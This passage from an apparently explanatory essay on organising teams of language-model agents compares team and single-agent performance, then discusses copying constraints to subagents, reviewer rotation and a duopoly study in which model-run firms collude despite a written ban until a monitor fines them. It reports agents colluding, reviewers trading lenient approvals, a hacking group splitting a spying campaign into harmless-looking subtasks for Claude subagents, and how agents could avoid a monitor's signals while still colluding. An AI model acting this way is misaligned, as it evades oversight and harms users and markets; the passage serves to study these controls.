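| Fixing software | 52% | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | −50.3% | −39.1% |

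The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%. In financial analysis, one subagent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations. The orchestrator could then combine their findings. In the crafting game, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

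Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is rough, and two results didn't fit it. Subagents lowered the score on command-line tasks, even though a single agent succeeded on just 34% of them. On office tasks, where a single agent scored 63%, agents that messaged one another directly did slightly better. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models exceed 45% on more tasks, so fewer of those tasks may now benefit from a team, although people also give stronger models harder work.

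Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern with two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Three existing methods for dividing work all did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks and on writing whole code repositories. With DeepSeek's model, they scored 67% to 71% on command-line tasks, while the single agent scored 77%. Two of the three beat the single agent on research reports, and most beat it on everyday tasks. Yuan and colleagues' own method, which creates a subagent only where it predicts a bridge, came within about two points of the single agent on the coding tasks. On everyday tasks it scored 72%, against 54% for the single agent. Allowing more agents or more levels of delegation didn't reliably help.

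How long the system runs also matters. Zarov and colleagues ran organisations for up to 12 hours on open-ended research and engineering problems. The single agent led for roughly the first 0.4 hours, while the organisations were hiring and planning. Organisations with two or four specialists then overtook it and finished slightly ahead, scoring 19.2 and 19.8 out of 100 compared with the single agent's 18.5. The organisation with eight specialists scored 18.1.

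For a small theatre's website, these results support using a single agent, perhaps with subagents for separate questions such as which payment providers the theatre could use. The case is stronger if the task involves an ethical limit, given how Shen and colleagues' teams treated such limits. A large company with ten sites and a deadline may still need units, in which case it also needs rules that apply to all of them.

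### Rules that apply to every unit

The simplest rule is to have a program copy the user's constraints into every order. No requirement can then get lost in a handoff, and the only drawback is a slightly longer prompt. Agents may still fail to follow the constraints they receive, as Shen and colleagues' software teams did even when their brief included the ethical limit.

Copying a rule to every subagent also can't stop a harm that isn't visible in any single order. Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate Claude subagents. Each subagent could have had a rule against hacking and seen nothing that broke it. The same problem can arise without malice when an orchestrator's units each handle a harmless part of a customer's private data. Someone has to check the combined result against such rules.

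Rotating members, which Tirole recommended as a defence against the exchange of favours, adds little when subagents stop running after each task, because the members already change constantly. But their shared notes persist, and if these record that the backend and test units approve each other's changes quickly, new subagents may continue the practice. Deleting the notes would also delete useful conventions, and replacing members can have serious drawbacks, as the TeamTR experiment showed. It may be better to keep the members and change who reviews whom. If the orchestrator picks one of ten reviewers at random for each change, the backend unit has a 10% chance of getting the same reviewer next time, so a promise to return a favour is worth a tenth as much. Random assignment would not remove any leniency that all ten reviewers share.

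The theory of exclusive membership suggests that existing members shouldn't have the final say on admitting a newcomer if it would reduce their shares. The orchestrator could decide instead, and give each newcomer its own token budget so that the others lose nothing. Someone outside the group should also be able to refuse an entrant or close the group, because easy entry helped the Hugging Face attack grow. This evidence comes from one incident, and nobody varied the entry rule to test its effect.

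The evidence for having an authority that settles disputes is better, since even a lead that could only advise helped Paliskara and colleagues' Claude teams. Such an authority has limited attention, so it is more effective when good boundaries reduce the number of disputes. If one in ten matching decisions leads to a dispute, the functional division of the ticket site produces about 2.3 disputes for the orchestrator to settle and the product division about 0.3. Units also need instructions to stop and ask when their work keeps disappearing, so that they don't end up fighting like the agents in Anthropic's migration experiment.

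### Public sanctions in a market with two sellers

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether penalties succeed where a written rule fails. Two language-model agents ran competing firms that made the same two products. Every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total quantity rose. Firms can collude in such a market by dividing it, with each making mostly one product and leaving the other to its rival. Some specialisation is normal when the firms' costs differ, so the researchers measured how far it exceeded the level expected if each firm acted only in its own interest.

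The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rule, and in the second, their prompts banned collusion. In the third, a program monitored the public market data for signs of collusion, such as high concentration or simultaneous changes in output. It could warn a firm, fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspend it from the market. Both firms saw public notices of these measures, and a firm that changed its behaviour could earn credits to reduce its penalties.

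| | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average with two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and collusion between GPT-5 Mini firms was higher with it. This is also evidence on copied constraints, because every agent had the rule in its prompt and a reason to break it. Penalties reduced collusion for all six combinations of models. They fit a simple condition for deterrence,

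p · S ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is what a firm gains per round by colluding, p is the probability that the program detects it and acts, and S is the expected loss from the penalty. If colluding brings in $300 and the program acts 40% of the time, the penalty has to cost at least $750.

The threat alone was seldom enough, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. It's also uncertain how much of the improvement was real, because the program penalised concentration and specialisation, the same two quantities the researchers used to measure collusion. A firm could learn to avoid those signs and still restrict its output. Lower profits would suggest more competition, but fines lower profits too. Firms also learned from the notices what the program was monitoring and how to recover, so the improvement may have come partly from regular feedback. A condition with the same notices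 but no fines would separate the effect of the feedback from that of the fines.

A two-firm market with no newcomers also differs from a hierarchy in how penalties work. The firms were told to maximise profit, so a fine affected their goal. Punishment in Zarov and colleagues' public goods game likewise worked on agents with payoffs to lose. But losing points may not affect a subagent told to finish a piece of code, unless its prompt or training makes points matter. Taking away its computing time would affect it, but could also damage the work that the orchestrator needs.

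The warning signs would also have to change, because specialisation was suspicious in the market but is what the orchestrator asked for on the ticket site. A monitor there could look for units whose requests for computing time repeatedly rise together, or for reviewers that approve code that later fails. Both signs can have innocent causes, such as a busy week or a difficult task, so the orchestrator would do better to start with a warning and an inspection than with a fine.
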